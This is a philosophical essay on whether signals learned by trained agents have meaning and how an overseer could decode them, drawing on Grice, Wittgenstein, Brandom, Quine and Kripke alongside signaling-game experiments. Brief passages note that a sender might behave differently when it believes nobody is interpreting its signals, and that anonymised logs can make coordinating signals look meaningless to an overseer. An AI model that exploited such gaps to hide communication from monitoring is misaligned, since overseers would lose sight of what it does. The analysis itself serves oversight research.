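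Proxies are also of limited help with a learned protocol. When two networks settle on M1, they don't send it on behalf of anyone like a town or a tax office. If the developers adopted the decoding table and authorized the sender to make reports for them, M1 could be the developers' assertion that the state is S1 or S2, but because of their decision and not because of anything the agents learned.

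In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Nickel takes a position between full speech and no speech. He argues that systems that generate language can write original messages and simulate speaker meaning, and that law or convention can make someone else responsible for what they produce. Green and Michel reply that promising and asserting do not come in degrees, so it is unclear what it would mean to partly promise or partly assert something.

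More recently, Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, have been skeptical that language models can make assertions. They argue that an agent's outputs must have the function of describing something and that, because assertion is a social practice with norms, the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but other agents would still be unable to sanction it.

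Much the same is true of M1. Training gave the sender a rule that helps the receiver match its acts to the state, which is plausibly a descriptive function. But the reward comes from the game, and the receiver cannot hold the sender to account. This shows at most that the sender does not assert anything. Grice does not mention sanctions in his definition of speaker meaning, and his examples include a deliberate frown and a little push toward the door.

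*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further and argues that the text language models produce has no meaning, though it accepts that they are very good at producing fluent and informative text. Both claims can be true under Grice's distinction, since measles spots are also informative without anyone meaning anything by them.

An overseer may find it more useful to look for each intention separately than to decide whether the sender "really" means something. Unlike a lookup policy, a sender that is trying to produce A1 will change its signals when the receiver's responses change. A sender that also relies on recognition will care whether the receiver trusts it, and may behave differently when it believes that nobody is interpreting its signals. A record of M1s sent under fixed rules would not reveal these differences in behavior.

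### Coordination without a shared code

Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment with agents in separate environments shows how a pair can coordinate perfectly without a shared code. The state was red or green, and the receiver could open or close a switch. Both agents received a reward of 1 for the right act and -1 for the wrong one. In some runs the receiver had to open the switch when the state was red, and in others when it was green. Each agent sometimes sent signals and sometimes received them.

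For every signal, each agent recorded the rewards it had earned from sending the signal in each state and, separately, the rewards it had earned from each act it took on receiving the signal. The agents invented signals as they needed them and forgot those they stopped using. After 10,000 episodes, the researchers introduced new partners and ran another 10,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

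They measured whether the receiver met the sender's intent by checking whether the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. The table gives averages over all runs at the end of each phase.

| Group | Reward, first phase | Intent met, first phase | Reward, second phase | Intent met, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, joined by a third | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 | 70% |
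| Three agents who all interact, joined by a fourth | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, two of whom interact only in the second phase | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 | 69% |

The figure of 49 percent does not mean that a typical pair failed half of the time. In about 40 percent of runs the receiver met the sender's intent in nearly every episode, and in about another 40 percent it almost never did. Where it never did, the agents had settled on opposite codes. If red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it, the codes of two such agents, A and B, look like this:

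| Signal | A sends, B acts | B sends, A acts |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Red, so B opens | Green, so A closes |
| c2 | Green, so B closes | Red, so A opens |

The receiver performs the right act in all four cases. But when the state is red, A sends c1 and B responds by opening the switch, whereas A would close the switch if it received c1 itself.

This happens about half of the time because the agents keep separate records for sending and receiving, so they are in effect playing two signaling games, one in each direction. Each game has two equally good signaling systems, and nothing makes the agents choose the same system in both.

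The information in c1 depends on whether an observer knows who sent it. If A sent it, the probability that the state is red rises from 1/2 to 1, so c1 carries one bit. If B sent it, c1 carries one bit in favor of green. But if an overseer's log omits the senders' names, and A and B send equally often, half of the c1s in the log come from red states and half from green ones. Those are the same odds as without the signal, so c1 carries no information about the state. The overseer would see two agents coordinating perfectly with signals that appear meaningless.

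If A sent three-quarters of the signals, the log would show red in 75 percent of the rounds with c1, and c1 would seem to carry 0.19 bits. The overseer might mistake c1 for a noisy sign of red, although neither agent uses it noisily.

### Why a third agent matters

When a third agent joined a pair with opposite codes, it heard c1 from A when the state was red and from B when it was green. The agents' records did not include the sender of each signal, so the newcomer could not learn a separate code for each partner. Average reward across all runs settled at 0.80, which means the agents chose the right act in nine rounds out of ten. Pairs that already shared a code recovered fully, so the losses came from pairs that did not.

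Three agents who all interact from the start cannot keep opposite codes and still succeed. A has only one rule for interpreting signals, and it must work for both B and C, so B and C have to send by the same code. B's rule must work for both A and C, so they also have to send by the same code. All three therefore send and interpret signals by one code. Groups of three learned more slowly at first, earning an average of 0.36 over the first 100 episodes, compared with 0.60 for pairs.

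The number of agents does not by itself ensure a shared code. In the third experiment, two of the three agents could signal only to the remaining agent during the first phase. Those two had to use the same code to succeed with the remaining agent, but it could use the opposite code when it signaled to them. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same problem with four agents in two groups. They suggest giving two agents a shared code by training them with a third, which can leave afterward.

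### Misunderstanding or two sound codes

Kondylidis and colleagues call the opposite codes successful misunderstandings. This is questionable, because their measure of intent doesn't capture an intention in Grice's sense. The sender doesn't know which act earns a reward in which state and never sees what the receiver does. It therefore has no particular act it wants the receiver to perform, and Lewis's derivation cannot begin. What the sender would do on receiving c1 reflects its own rule for receiving, and it doesn't follow that the sender is trying to get B to do the same.

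On the informational and functional accounts, each agent has its own reliable code. The signal c1 means red when A sends it and green when B does, and neither agent ever sends a false signal. Similarly, a Greek and a Bulgarian who know each other's languages can each speak their own without confusion, even though the Greek word for "yes" sounds much like the Bulgarian word for "no".

The difference is that the Greek and the Bulgarian know they are using two languages. If A assumed that B interprets c1 as A does, A would infer that B had closed the switch when the state was red. Since B's act earned a reward, A would wrongly conclude that closing the switch is right in that state. That would be a misunderstanding, but the agents in the experiment never draw such inferences. It seems more accurate to say that they have two working codes, and that anyone who assumes they share one will misunderstand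 them.

An overseer trying to find out what A means by c1 could make this mistake by giving A the signal and watching what it does. A would close the switch, and the overseer would write "green" in the decoding table, although A sends c1 only when the state is red.

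## Meaning as use and as inferential role

An overseer who wrote "green" beside c1 would have looked only at how A responds to the signal, but A also uses the signal by sending it. Use theories explain a sign's meaning by the whole pattern of its use in a practice. Inferentialism focuses on one kind of use, reasoning, and explains a sign's meaning by its inferential role.

The two approaches are related. In *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, MacFarlane (2009) traces the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism partly to Brandom's view of how meaning relates to use, and quotes his remark that inferring "is a kind of doing". But someone can hold that meaning depends on use without holding that it depends on inference. The difference matters for M1 in the three-state game, because M1 is used regularly but its receiver draws no conclusions from it.

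### The builders

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language is the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the kind of stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein calls such a practice, including both the words and the actions, a language-game.

Wittgenstein's example of the builder and his assistant is nearly a signaling game. The state is the kind of stone the builder needs next, and the two succeed if the assistant brings it. The assistant learns by training, because he has no language to ask for an explanation in. A teacher may point to a slab and say "slab", and the learner may then picture a slab whenever he hears the word. But the purpose of the call is not to produce a picture. The same pointing with different training would also have led to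 a different understanding. If the learner had been rewarded for stepping away from whatever the teacher named, "slab" would have become a warning. Wittgenstein compares the role of training to that of the brake mechanism that makes a rod a brake lever. He suggests that someone who acts on the call in the right way understands it.

By this standard, the receiver in the three-state game understands M1, because it always answers M1 with A1. A full description of M1's use would include both agents' rules and what the agents gain by following them. The decodings "the state is S1 or S2", "the state is S1" and "perform A1" each give part of this description, and a use theorist need not choose between them.

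Wittgenstein also gives a reason not to worry about whether M1 is a report or an instruction. The words "five slabs" can report how many slabs are in a pile or order someone to bring five. A speaker could use the same tone of voice for both, so the difference lies in the part the words play in the game. The agents use M1 in only one way, so they have no second use to contrast it with.

### Whether meaning is use

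Correia (2019), in *Meaningful play*, distinguishes two readings of Wittgenstein's remark that, in a large class of cases, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Paul Horwich reads it as a theory of what meaning is. On his view, every word has some property of its use that makes it mean what it does, and linguists could discover these properties. Correia prefers to read the remark as advice about method, on which someone who wants to know what a word means should study how people use it and not expect to find a separate thing that is its meaning. Correia argues that this reading fits better with Wittgenstein's picture of language as a varied family of practices that need not have anything in common.

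Horwich looks for a law of use behind each word. According to a review of his book *Reflections on Meaning*, such a law states that people regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. For example, "bachelor" has its meaning because people accept the sentence "The bachelors are the unmarried men". The law is supposed to explain everything else people do with the word.

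Such a law is hard to find for M1. The agents do not accept or reject sentences, although one could count sending M1 as accepting it, in which case the sender accepts M1 in S1 and S2. The only other use of M1 is the receiver's response, A1, which the sender's habit does not explain by itself. To explain it, an overseer would also have to mention the payoffs and the training, which the functional account describes. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* argues similarly that, in human language, dispositions to accept sentences do not explain how people use words.

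The methodological reading avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a single law. Correia thinks signaling games suit this reading well, since a model of one must specify the agents, their situation and their purpose as well as the signals. But the advice to study use does not settle which uses matter.

### Labels and descriptions

For Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, the uses that matter are those in reasoning, which separate applying a concept from merely responding reliably. A chunk of iron reliably rusts in damp surroundings, but nobody would credit it with a concept of dampness. Learning to respond reliably is not enough either. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red. Brandom denies that the parrot would be describing anything as red, because it wouldn't know that red things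 are colored or that they cannot be wholly green.

People can be in the parrot's position. Brandom imagines a wand that lights up only when it points at something "grivey". Its owner might find that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and microphones are not. The owner could then apply the word without ever making a mistake, yet have no idea what follows from a cat being grivey. Brandom draws here on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe things, rather than merely label them, only because they have a place in a "space of implications".

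What follows from a signal may be a conclusion about what to do. Suppose someone clearing out an attic finds a red, yellow or green sticker on every box. The stickers are only labels until the person learns that the owner wants to throw away the red boxes, keep the green ones and look again at the yellow ones.

Knowing when to apply an expression is therefore not enough to understand it. Brandom illustrates this with the sentences "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone in a position to assert one is generally in a position to assert the other. But only the first implies that lightning will not kill the speaker this afternoon. A record of the states in which the sender uses M1 likewise gives the circumstances of its use but not the consequences.

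### The case against M1

Brandom describes the builders' calls as vocal but not verbal. In his view, nobody can order an assistant to bring a slab without also being able to say "This is a slab", a claim that could serve as a reason for something else. By this standard, M1 is neither a report nor an instruction. A strict inferentialist could set out the argument as follows:

1. A signal has conceptual content for an agent only if the agent can treat it as a reason for or against something else.
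2. To treat a signal as a reason, an agent must be able to draw conclusions from it, alone or together with other information.
3. In the three-state game, the sender only sends M1 when it sees S1 or S2, and the receiver only answers M1 with A1.
4. Having a fixed response to something is not drawing a conclusion from it, or rusting iron would draw conclusions too.
5. Therefore, M1 has no conceptual content for either agent.

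Someone could object that if "throw this away" follows from a red sticker on an attic box, "perform A1" should likewise follow from M1. An inferentialist can reply that the person in the attic can combine the sticker with other information. They would stop and ask if they found the owner's passport in a box with a red sticker. The receiver's response to M1 does not depend on other information in this way. A frozen receiver would keep performing A1 even if S2 became so common that A2 was the better act.

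This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how the receiver works. A receiver that calculated the best act from the payoffs and probabilities would also answer M1 with A1 in the original game. It would draw a practical conclusion from M1 each time, so the premise about fixed responses would be false of it. Capone's executor is an intermediate case, because what it does with a message also depends on the new grid in front of it. An overseer who only watched the original game could not tell a receiver that calculates from one with a fixed response.

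### Whether inference comes in degrees

Another reply is that there is no sharp boundary between responding and inferring. To those who think the builders' language is incomplete because it consists only of orders, Wittgenstein asks whether our own language was complete before it included the symbols of chemistry. He compares such additions to the suburbs of an old city, and asks how many houses it takes before a town begins to be a town. On this view, an agent that can draw a few conclusions from its signals has a little of the understanding that human speakers have.

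Brandom holds that practices in which people give and ask for reasons differ in kind from simpler ones, though they may have grown out of them. He calls these practices the "downtown" of language, on which all its suburbs depend. Turbanti (2019), in *Rationality and the variety of language games*, explains that Wittgenstein agrees with Brandom that norms govern the use of language, but would not use those norms to separate beings that have language from those that do not. Brandom is willing to let others call labels a kind of concept, as long as they do not credit the users of labels with abilities that only descriptions provide.

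The appeal to degrees makes it hard to say exactly when a growing protocol would acquire conceptual content. It does not help M1 much, because a receiver with one fixed response to a signal is at the bottom of any scale of inferential ability. But it suggests that an overseer could more usefully ask how much inference a protocol supports than whether it counts as a language.

### What a richer protocol would need

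A protocol would support more inference if agents could combine its signals. Wittgenstein extends the builders' language with letters used as numerals, the words "this" and "there", and color samples. The builder can then call "d, slab, there" while showing a sample and pointing, and the assistant takes four slabs of that color to that place. An assistant who has learned the parts can obey orders he has never heard before.

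The receiver would also need to go through several steps before acting. Suppose the sender in the three-state game could follow M1 with a signal for "not S1". A receiver that combined the two signals would conclude that the state is S2 and perform A2, which earns 6 instead of 4. To do this, it would have to remember what M1 ruled out and wait for the next signal instead of performing A1 at once.

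This example requires negation. LaCroix describes a game by Shane Steinert-Threlkeld with twice as many states as basic signals, in which the sender can add a marker to any signal to turn it into a signal for a different state. An inferentialist would also require the negation of a claim to be compatible with everything except that claim. In the three-state game, "not M2" should support the same conclusions as M1, because both leave S1 and S2 open.

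Negation also requires an agent to handle a signal without acting on it. A receiver that performed A3 after getting "not M2" would be responding as if M2 had arrived alone. Brandom makes the same point with the sentence "If the red light is on, then there is a biscuit in the drawer". A creature that understood this sentence would take the light into account before going to the drawer. It could consider the claim that there is a biscuit without accepting it.

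Finally, the agents would need a way to challenge each other. According to Turbanti, Brandom holds that speakers who assert something must justify it if challenged, accept what follows from it, and revise any other commitments that conflict with it. If the sender saw the state through a faulty camera, for example, the receiver might question M1 and the sender might answer with a reading from a second camera. The exchange would count as a challenge only if the receiver would stop relying on M1 if the second reading showed S3.

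Even this may not be sufficient. Turbanti reports a thought experiment by the philosopher John McDowell about Martians who communicate in a very different way and play games with words for fun. They might work out all the rules that govern human assertions without realizing that people use assertions to say how things are. Brandom replies that he is only trying to show how a practice of giving reasons already involves content, not to reduce content to moves in a game. McDowell's worry is less pressing for trained agents, because the rewards tie their signals to states of the world from the start.

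### Does the receiver use the parts?

An agent can respond correctly to a combined signal without drawing on its parts. Wittgenstein imagines a foreigner who has often heard the order "Bring me a slab" and thinks it is one long word. The foreigner might still use it correctly. For a native speaker, the order is four words because the speaker's language also contains sentences such as "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs", not because of a thought that accompanies it.

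LaCroix uses the game about the professor's clothes to show that the standard receiver in a signaling game is like the foreigner. One sender signals "dress" or "suit", and another signals "red" or "blue". The four outfits are equally likely, and the receiver has learned the right act for each pair of signals, so each pair carries two bits. The second sender then replaces "red" with a new signal, "rouge", and uses it in the same states.

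A receiver that interpreted the parts would not know what "rouge" meant, but it would still know from "dress" that the outfit was not a suit. The pair "dress, rouge" would therefore carry one bit. But the standard receiver, which learns only about whole pairs, has to start a new urn for "dress, rouge", with one ball for each of the four acts, so the pair carries no information about what it will do. The color signal is "rouge" half of the time, which gives these averages:

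| Receiver | Pairs with "blue" | Pairs with "rouge" | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns whole pairs | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Interprets the parts | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

In a simulation by Freeborn that introduced the new signal after 50,000 rounds, the standard receiver lost almost one bit, as expected.

The change does not affect how much the signals reveal about the states, because the senders still divide up the outfits the same way. LaCroix concludes that the signals are compositional for the senders but not for the receiver. An overseer who worked out the meanings of "dress" and "red" from the senders' behavior alone would wrongly assume that the receiver understood them separately.

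LaCroix also argues that a different learning rule would not solve the problem, because the argument concerns what the receiver does at a given moment, regardless of how it learned to do it. He thinks the solution is a different kind of game, such as one in which additional agents learn to direct the basic senders and receiver. Freeborn accepts this diagnosis of the standard receiver, but keeps the same game and changes what the receiver can learn.

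### Freeborn's two receivers

Freeborn's minimalist receiver has a separate urn for each of the signals "dress", "suit", "red" and "blue". When it succeeds after "dress" and "red", it adds a ball for the red-dress act to both urns. In the long run, half of the balls in the "dress" urn are for the red dress and half are for the blue dress, while the "red" urn is split equally between the red dress and the red suit. Together, the two urns give the red dress a share of 1/2, the blue dress and the red suit 1/4 each, and the blue suit nothing.

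If the receiver chose acts in proportion to these shares, it would be wrong half of the time. Freeborn therefore has it exaggerate the differences between them with a function called softmax, which gives each act a weight:

weight(act) = exp(share / T)

The receiver chooses acts in proportion to their weights, and a lower temperature, T, more strongly favors the act with the highest weight. If T is 0.05, for example, the receiver chooses the red dress about 99 percent of the time. When "rouge" replaces "red", only the "dress" urn helps, so the receiver is equally likely to choose the red dress or the blue dress. In Freeborn's simulation, this receiver lost almost half a bit of information.

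The generalist receiver learns about single signals and pairs at the same time, keeping urns for both and recording which acts have succeeded after each. It normally chooses its act based on the whole pair, as the standard receiver does, and it reaches a signaling system just as often. Its response to "dress, rouge" depends on a further assumption. If it treats every combination that includes a new signal as entirely new, it loses almost one bit. If it assumes that the new signal has no bearing on what it has learned about "dress", it loses only about half a bit, but it takes longer to learn what "rouge" means.

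Both versions of the generalist have learned the same things about "dress", but only one uses that knowledge when it meets a new word. Freeborn considers the objection that such receivers have the solution built in, and replies that they are simply more general learners. This is a good answer for the urns, but it is less convincing for the assumption about new signals, which Freeborn supplies and the receiver does not learn.

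The minimalist also cannot learn some kinds of combination. Suppose that the second sender signals "true" or "reverse" instead of a color, so that "suit, reverse" means a dress. Each of the four signals would then go with a dress half of the time and a suit the other half. Adding up the urns would always produce a tie, which softmax cannot break. Freeborn suggests that both models could learn operations with this structure, such as exclusive "or", but only the generalist could. The minimalist can therefore combine "red" with "dress", but it could not learn the kind of negation that an inferentialist asks for.

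Passing the replacement test would not satisfy Brandom either. He holds that an agent that learns to respond to combinations of features has only mastered compound labels, unless something further follows from applying them. The minimalist uses "dress" to exclude two acts, which the standard receiver cannot do. If inference comes in degrees, this is a small step up from a fixed response. But the minimalist cannot use "dress" to support or reject another claim, because it makes no claims.

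An overseer could try the same test on trained networks by replacing one symbol in a message with a new one. A large drop in performance could mean that the network relied on the original symbol, or that the unfamiliar symbol disrupted its processing of the rest of the message. Repeating the test with several new symbols, or leaving the symbol out, would help distinguish these explanations.

### What an overseer would have to master

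On a use theory, an overseer who understands M1 knows when the sender sends it, how the receiver responds, and what the agents gain from the exchange. The overseer should be able to replace either agent without lowering the payoffs, and to recognize an M1 sent in S3 as a mistake. To understand c1, the overseer would have to know how A and B each send and respond to it. A follower of Horwich would also want to know what explains these habits.

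On Brandom's account, understanding an utterance means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. The agents in the three-state game have no such commitments, so an overseer has nothing of this kind to understand. The overseer can still conclude from M1 that the state is not S3, but only in the way one would from a photocell. Brandom contrasts the photocell with a person who reports that a traffic light is red. Listeners can use what the person said as a premise, not just the fact that the person said it.

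The decoding table makes this difference easy to miss because it translates M1 as an English sentence, "The state is S1 or S2". That sentence follows from "The state is S1", rules out "The state is S3" and has a negation. M1 has none of these relations for the agents, so an overseer who reads the table may expect inferences that the receiver never makes. Even a perfect dictionary could mislead an overseer in the game about clothes. An overseer who looked up "dress" and "rouge" would expect the receiver to choose one of the two dresses, but at first the standard receiver would choose a suit half of the time.

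## What a decoding table leaves undetermined

An overseer compiles a decoding table from a finite number of observed signals. After a thousand rounds of the three-state game, every M1 in the record will have come from S1 or S2. This supports the entry "The state is S1 or S2", but it equally supports any other entry that is true in S1 and S2 and false in S3. This is partly the ordinary problem of generalizing from a sample, and more observation reduces the risk of error. Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that even a complete record of what the agents would do is compatible with more than one table.

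### Rival manuals of translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker assents. He has to ask because people volunteer only one remark at a time. Someone who says "Rabbit" might also have agreed to "Animal", but the linguist couldn't learn this just by listening.

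Quine thinks this method can show that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match as whole sentences, with only the normal uncertainty of induction, but it cannot show that "gavagai" is a word for rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) and an undetached part of a rabbit, so pointing to one is pointing to all three. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to know which expression means "the same".

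The problem can arise in a signaling game whose signals have parts. Suppose a sender watches a field through a camera. In training it sees single snapshots, and it sends g if there is a rabbit and h if there is not. Later it sees pairs of snapshots, and it sends g followed by k when both show the same rabbit. One decoding translates g as "rabbit" and another translates it as "rabbit stage", but both translate k as "the same".

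| What the sender sees | Signal | First decoding | Second decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit (training) | g | "There is a rabbit": true | "There is a rabbit stage": true |
| No rabbit (training) | h | "There is no rabbit": true | "There is no rabbit stage": true |
| One rabbit, in two snapshots (new) | g k | "This is the same rabbit": true | "This is the same rabbit stage": false |

The snapshots in the new state show two different stages, which seems to refute the second decoding unless its defender now translates k as "stages of the same animal". According to Quine, translators can always make compensating changes of this kind, so two manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He concludes that there is no fact about which manual is right.

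The argument depends on the premises that only dispositions to behave could make a translation correct, and that the compensating changes will always work, even across a whole language. Quine admits that he cannot give a full example of two rival manuals, because that would mean doing the entire work of translation twice.

Quine thinks it would be inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head, as critics of the first premise may want to do, even if it were feasible. He wants to know the usage that society has taught the speaker, not the speaker's private wiring. He also considers bilinguals, who seem bound to know which translation is right. He grants that a bilingual's nerves may correlate the two languages in some way, but another bilingual's nerves could correlate them differently while both people speak each language in the same way.

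Quine's reason for not looking inside is weaker for two trained networks, because no wider society shares their protocol. An overseer could examine whether the sender keeps a record of an animal from one snapshot to the next or compares the snapshots afresh. The answer would reveal something about how the sender works, but it would not clearly favor either decoding, because one could still describe the stored record as standing for a rabbit or for a series of rabbit stages. Testing the sender on more inputs would not help either, since Quine already allows the linguist every response the speakers would ever give. Belief matching would score the two decodings equally, because they leave a listener with the same beliefs about what the camera shows.

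For simple protocols, the best reply to Quine's argument is to translate whole signals rather than their parts. M1 has no parts, and its translation, "The state is S1 or S2", is a whole sentence tied directly to what the sender sees. Quine thinks a linguist can translate sentences of this kind by induction. His argument matters more for protocols that combine signals, such as "dress" with "red". Even there, an overseer who uses one translation manual consistently will predict the agents as well as an overseer who uses its rival.

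Quine's later writings, extracted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), treat translation manuals as better or worse, rather than simply right or wrong, depending on how smoothly people can converse and how well they can predict each other. But people who switch between two manuals from sentence to sentence may end up with nonsense. The false sentence in the table mixes two manuals, taking "rabbit stage" from one and "the same" from the other.

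According to the same extracts, translators in practice imagine themselves in the speaker's place and presume that the speaker's mind is much like their own, so no working linguist considers rabbit stages. This presumption is much less safe with neural networks, because a network may divide up a scene in ways that would not occur to a person.

### Plus, quus and a fourth state

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a puzzle that does not depend on Quine's restriction to behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* presents it as a conversation with a skeptic. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. The skeptic says that you should have answered 5, and suggests that you always used "plus" to mean "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below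 57 and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both addition and quus.

The skeptic agrees that the suggestion is wild, but demands a fact that makes it false. The fact can be of any kind, including something in your mind. It must make it true that you meant plus, and show that 125 is the answer you ought to give, not just the one you are inclined to give. Kripke rejects the reply that you told yourself to add. He points out, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he never gave himself an instruction about 68 + 57, only "a finite number of examples". The skeptic examines at least ten candidate facts and rejects them all.

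The puzzle would also apply to signals between trained agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes the observation that such arguments rely only on features of content, so they apply to anything that has content, mental or not. To put the puzzle in the three-state game, we can add a state, S4, that never came up in training. The last two columns show whether M1 would be true in each state under two rival decodings.

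| State | Sender's signal | M1 as "S1 or S2" | M1 as "S1, S2 or S4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | M1 | True | True |
| S2 | M1 | True | True |
| S3 | M2 | False | False |
| S4 (new) | Not yet observed | False | True |

Kripke has three objections to accounts that base meaning on dispositions, such as the obvious reply that the meaning of M1 depends on what the sender would do in S4. First, our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that nobody could live long enough to add them, so there is no answer that a person would give. Second, people are disposed to make systematic errors, which would count as correct answers if dispositions determined the rule. Third, a meaning should determine what someone ought to do, and a disposition determines only what they will do.

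The objection about finite dispositions is weak when applied to a trained agent. A frozen network with fixed-size inputs assigns a definite probability to each signal for every possible input, even though nobody could test them all. The overseer can copy the sender and show the copy S4. Each test can use a new copy with the same weights, so one test doesn't affect the next, as it might with a person.

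Suppose the copy sends M1 in S4. The test is then useful, because anyone who relied on the entry "S1 or S2" would have been misled in that state. But M1 may have covered S4 all along, or the sender may have made a mistake about an unfamiliar state. Repeating the test would only produce more M1s, so Kripke's other two objections remain, however easy the agent is to copy and probe.

Functional content allows a signal to be false, but this doesn't answer the skeptic, because it doesn't determine which signal the sender should have sent in S4. S4 has never helped to keep any signal in use, so on this account M1 and M2 are both false there.

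Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for such a fact. We may say that someone means green by "green" if, in enough cases, her use of the word agrees with ours. For a trained sender, the nearest thing to a community would be other senders trained on the same game. One could train many pairs from different starting weights and check whether their senders group S4 with S1 and S2 or with S3. If most of them agreed, a sender that grouped S4 differently would look like an exception. But networks that learn from the same rounds may share the same mistake.

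An overseer who wants to correct the agents can decide that S4 calls for M2 and train the sender accordingly. That decision settles what M1 will mean from now on, but leaves open what it meant before. The test result is enough for an overseer who only wants to predict the sender.

### What sameness of extension hides

Plus and quus agree on every sum in the sample, so the sample can't show which one is meant. Researchers who check translations against a limited set of objects can run into the same difficulty. *Neural Babel*, a 2025 UniReps project, trained a speaker network to describe a selection of objects. The speaker received five objects, labelled to show which ones fit a rule such as "red", "not red" or "red and circle", and produced a vector of 12 numbers. A listener network received the vector and one object, and judged whether the object belonged to the selection. It was right 99.56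 percent of the time.

A third network learned to translate the vectors into rules of up to three words. The researchers scored its translations in three ways:

| A translation counts as correct if it | All translations | Well-formed translations only |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly the rule the researchers used | 38.17% | Not given |
| Picks out the same objects | 43.24% | 70.81% |
| Covers every selected object, and perhaps others | 51.44% | 84.23% |

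Only 61 percent of the translations were well-formed rules. The researchers mainly blame the translator's design, which predicted each word independently of the others.

The second way of scoring accepts any rule with the same extension (the set of things the rule applies to), but it compares extensions only within a single group of five objects. If the red objects in a group are the only circles, "circle" counts as a correct translation of "red", although the two rules would pick out different objects if the group included a circle of another color. Such coincidences are common. The objects had three possible colors, shapes and outlines, which makes 27 kinds, and each group contained five of them. In 27 percent of the groups that include something red, "red" and "red or circle" pick out the same objects.

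Exact matching is too strict a test of the translator, because the speaker saw the objects and the selection but not the rule. If "red" and "circle" would have produced the same selection, the vector could not show which one the researchers had used. The score of 43.24 percent is fairer in this respect, but it doesn't show how the listener would apply the same vector to other objects.

The listener is a network, so anyone could test it by giving it the same vector with each of the 27 kinds of object and recording which ones it accepts. No two of the project's 72 rules apply to exactly the same kinds, so at most one rule would fit the results. The test could show whether the listener treats a vector as "red" or as "circle", even if the red objects in the group the speaker saw were exactly the circles.

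Two rules could agree on all 27 kinds of object and still be different. With only three colors, "not red" applies to the same objects as a rule that names the other two colors, but the two rules would give different answers for an object of a fourth color. Other rules agree on every possible object and differ only in how an agent applies them. A polygon has three sides if and only if its angles add up to 180 degrees, but counting sides is different from measuring angles. If part of the figure were covered, one method might fail where the other would succeed.

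The vectors also seem to encode more than the rules. The researchers subtracted the average vector and then compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.246 between vectors for the same rule and -0.069 between vectors for different rules. If each vector encoded only its rule, vectors for the same rule would have a similarity close to 1. The researchers suggest that the vectors may also reflect the particular group of objects, or how many of them the rule selects. A table that paired each vector with a rule would omit any such information, even if every rule in it were correct.

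### How to divide the world into states

Any comparison of extensions assumes a list of the states or kinds of object to compare. This list is given in the three-state game but not in the world. Birch calls the difficulty of choosing a list the partition problem, and Artiga separates it into the questions of how many states a model should include and what each state stands for in the world. A model of vervet alarm calls might distinguish only between predator and no predator, or it might separate nearby snakes from distant ones. If it has three states, they could stand for an eagle, a leopard and a snake, or equally for a screech, a growl and a hiss.

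Suppose the states of the three-state game are low, middle and high levels of water in a tank. The pressure at the bottom of the tank rises with the level, so the states could equally be described as low, middle and high pressure. If someone filled the tank to the middle with a liquid dense enough to produce high pressure, the state would be middle by level but high by pressure.

| Contents of the tank | Sender's signal | M1 as "the level is low or middle" | M1 as "the pressure is low or middle" |
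|---|---|---|---|
| Water, low (S1) | M1 | True | True |
| Water, middle (S2) | M1 | True | True |
| Water, high (S3) | M2 | False | False |
| Dense liquid, middle (new) | Not yet observed | True | False |

In training, the probabilities, payoffs and rules are the same whether S1 stands for a level or a pressure, so every calculation of informational or functional content gives the same result.

The functional content of M1 can also depend on the number of states, even when the agents' behavior stays the same. Suppose the water is warm in half of the S2 rounds, where A1 earns 6, and cold in the other half, where A1 earns 2. A1 still earns an average of 4 in S2, so neither agent has a reason to change its rule. If S2 is a single state, the functional content of M1 is S1 alone, as before. But if warm and cold S2 are separate states, A1 earns 2 more than the baseline in warm S2, and the functional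 content of M1 becomes three-quarters S1 and one-quarter warm S2.

Skyrms leaves the choice of states to the modeler. Artiga objects that what a monkey's call means does not seem to depend on a theorist's decisions. The alternative is an objective criterion for choosing the states. The biologists Searcy and Nowicki, for instance, look for what the receiver would benefit from knowing, which explains why a model of alarm calls should include eagles and not feathers. But Artiga argues that any criterion able to pick out what signals might refer to is probably already a theory of meaning, which is what the signaling model was supposed to provide.

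This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to derive meaning from the mathematics of information alone. It is less damaging to functional accounts, whose defenders can accept that they rely on a theory about what benefits the agents. Functional accounts are also easier to apply to trained agents than to monkeys, because biologists have to work out what affected the survival of a monkey's ancestors, while an overseer can often read the program that calculated the reward. If the program used the water's level and not its pressure, that is a reason to describe the states as levels.

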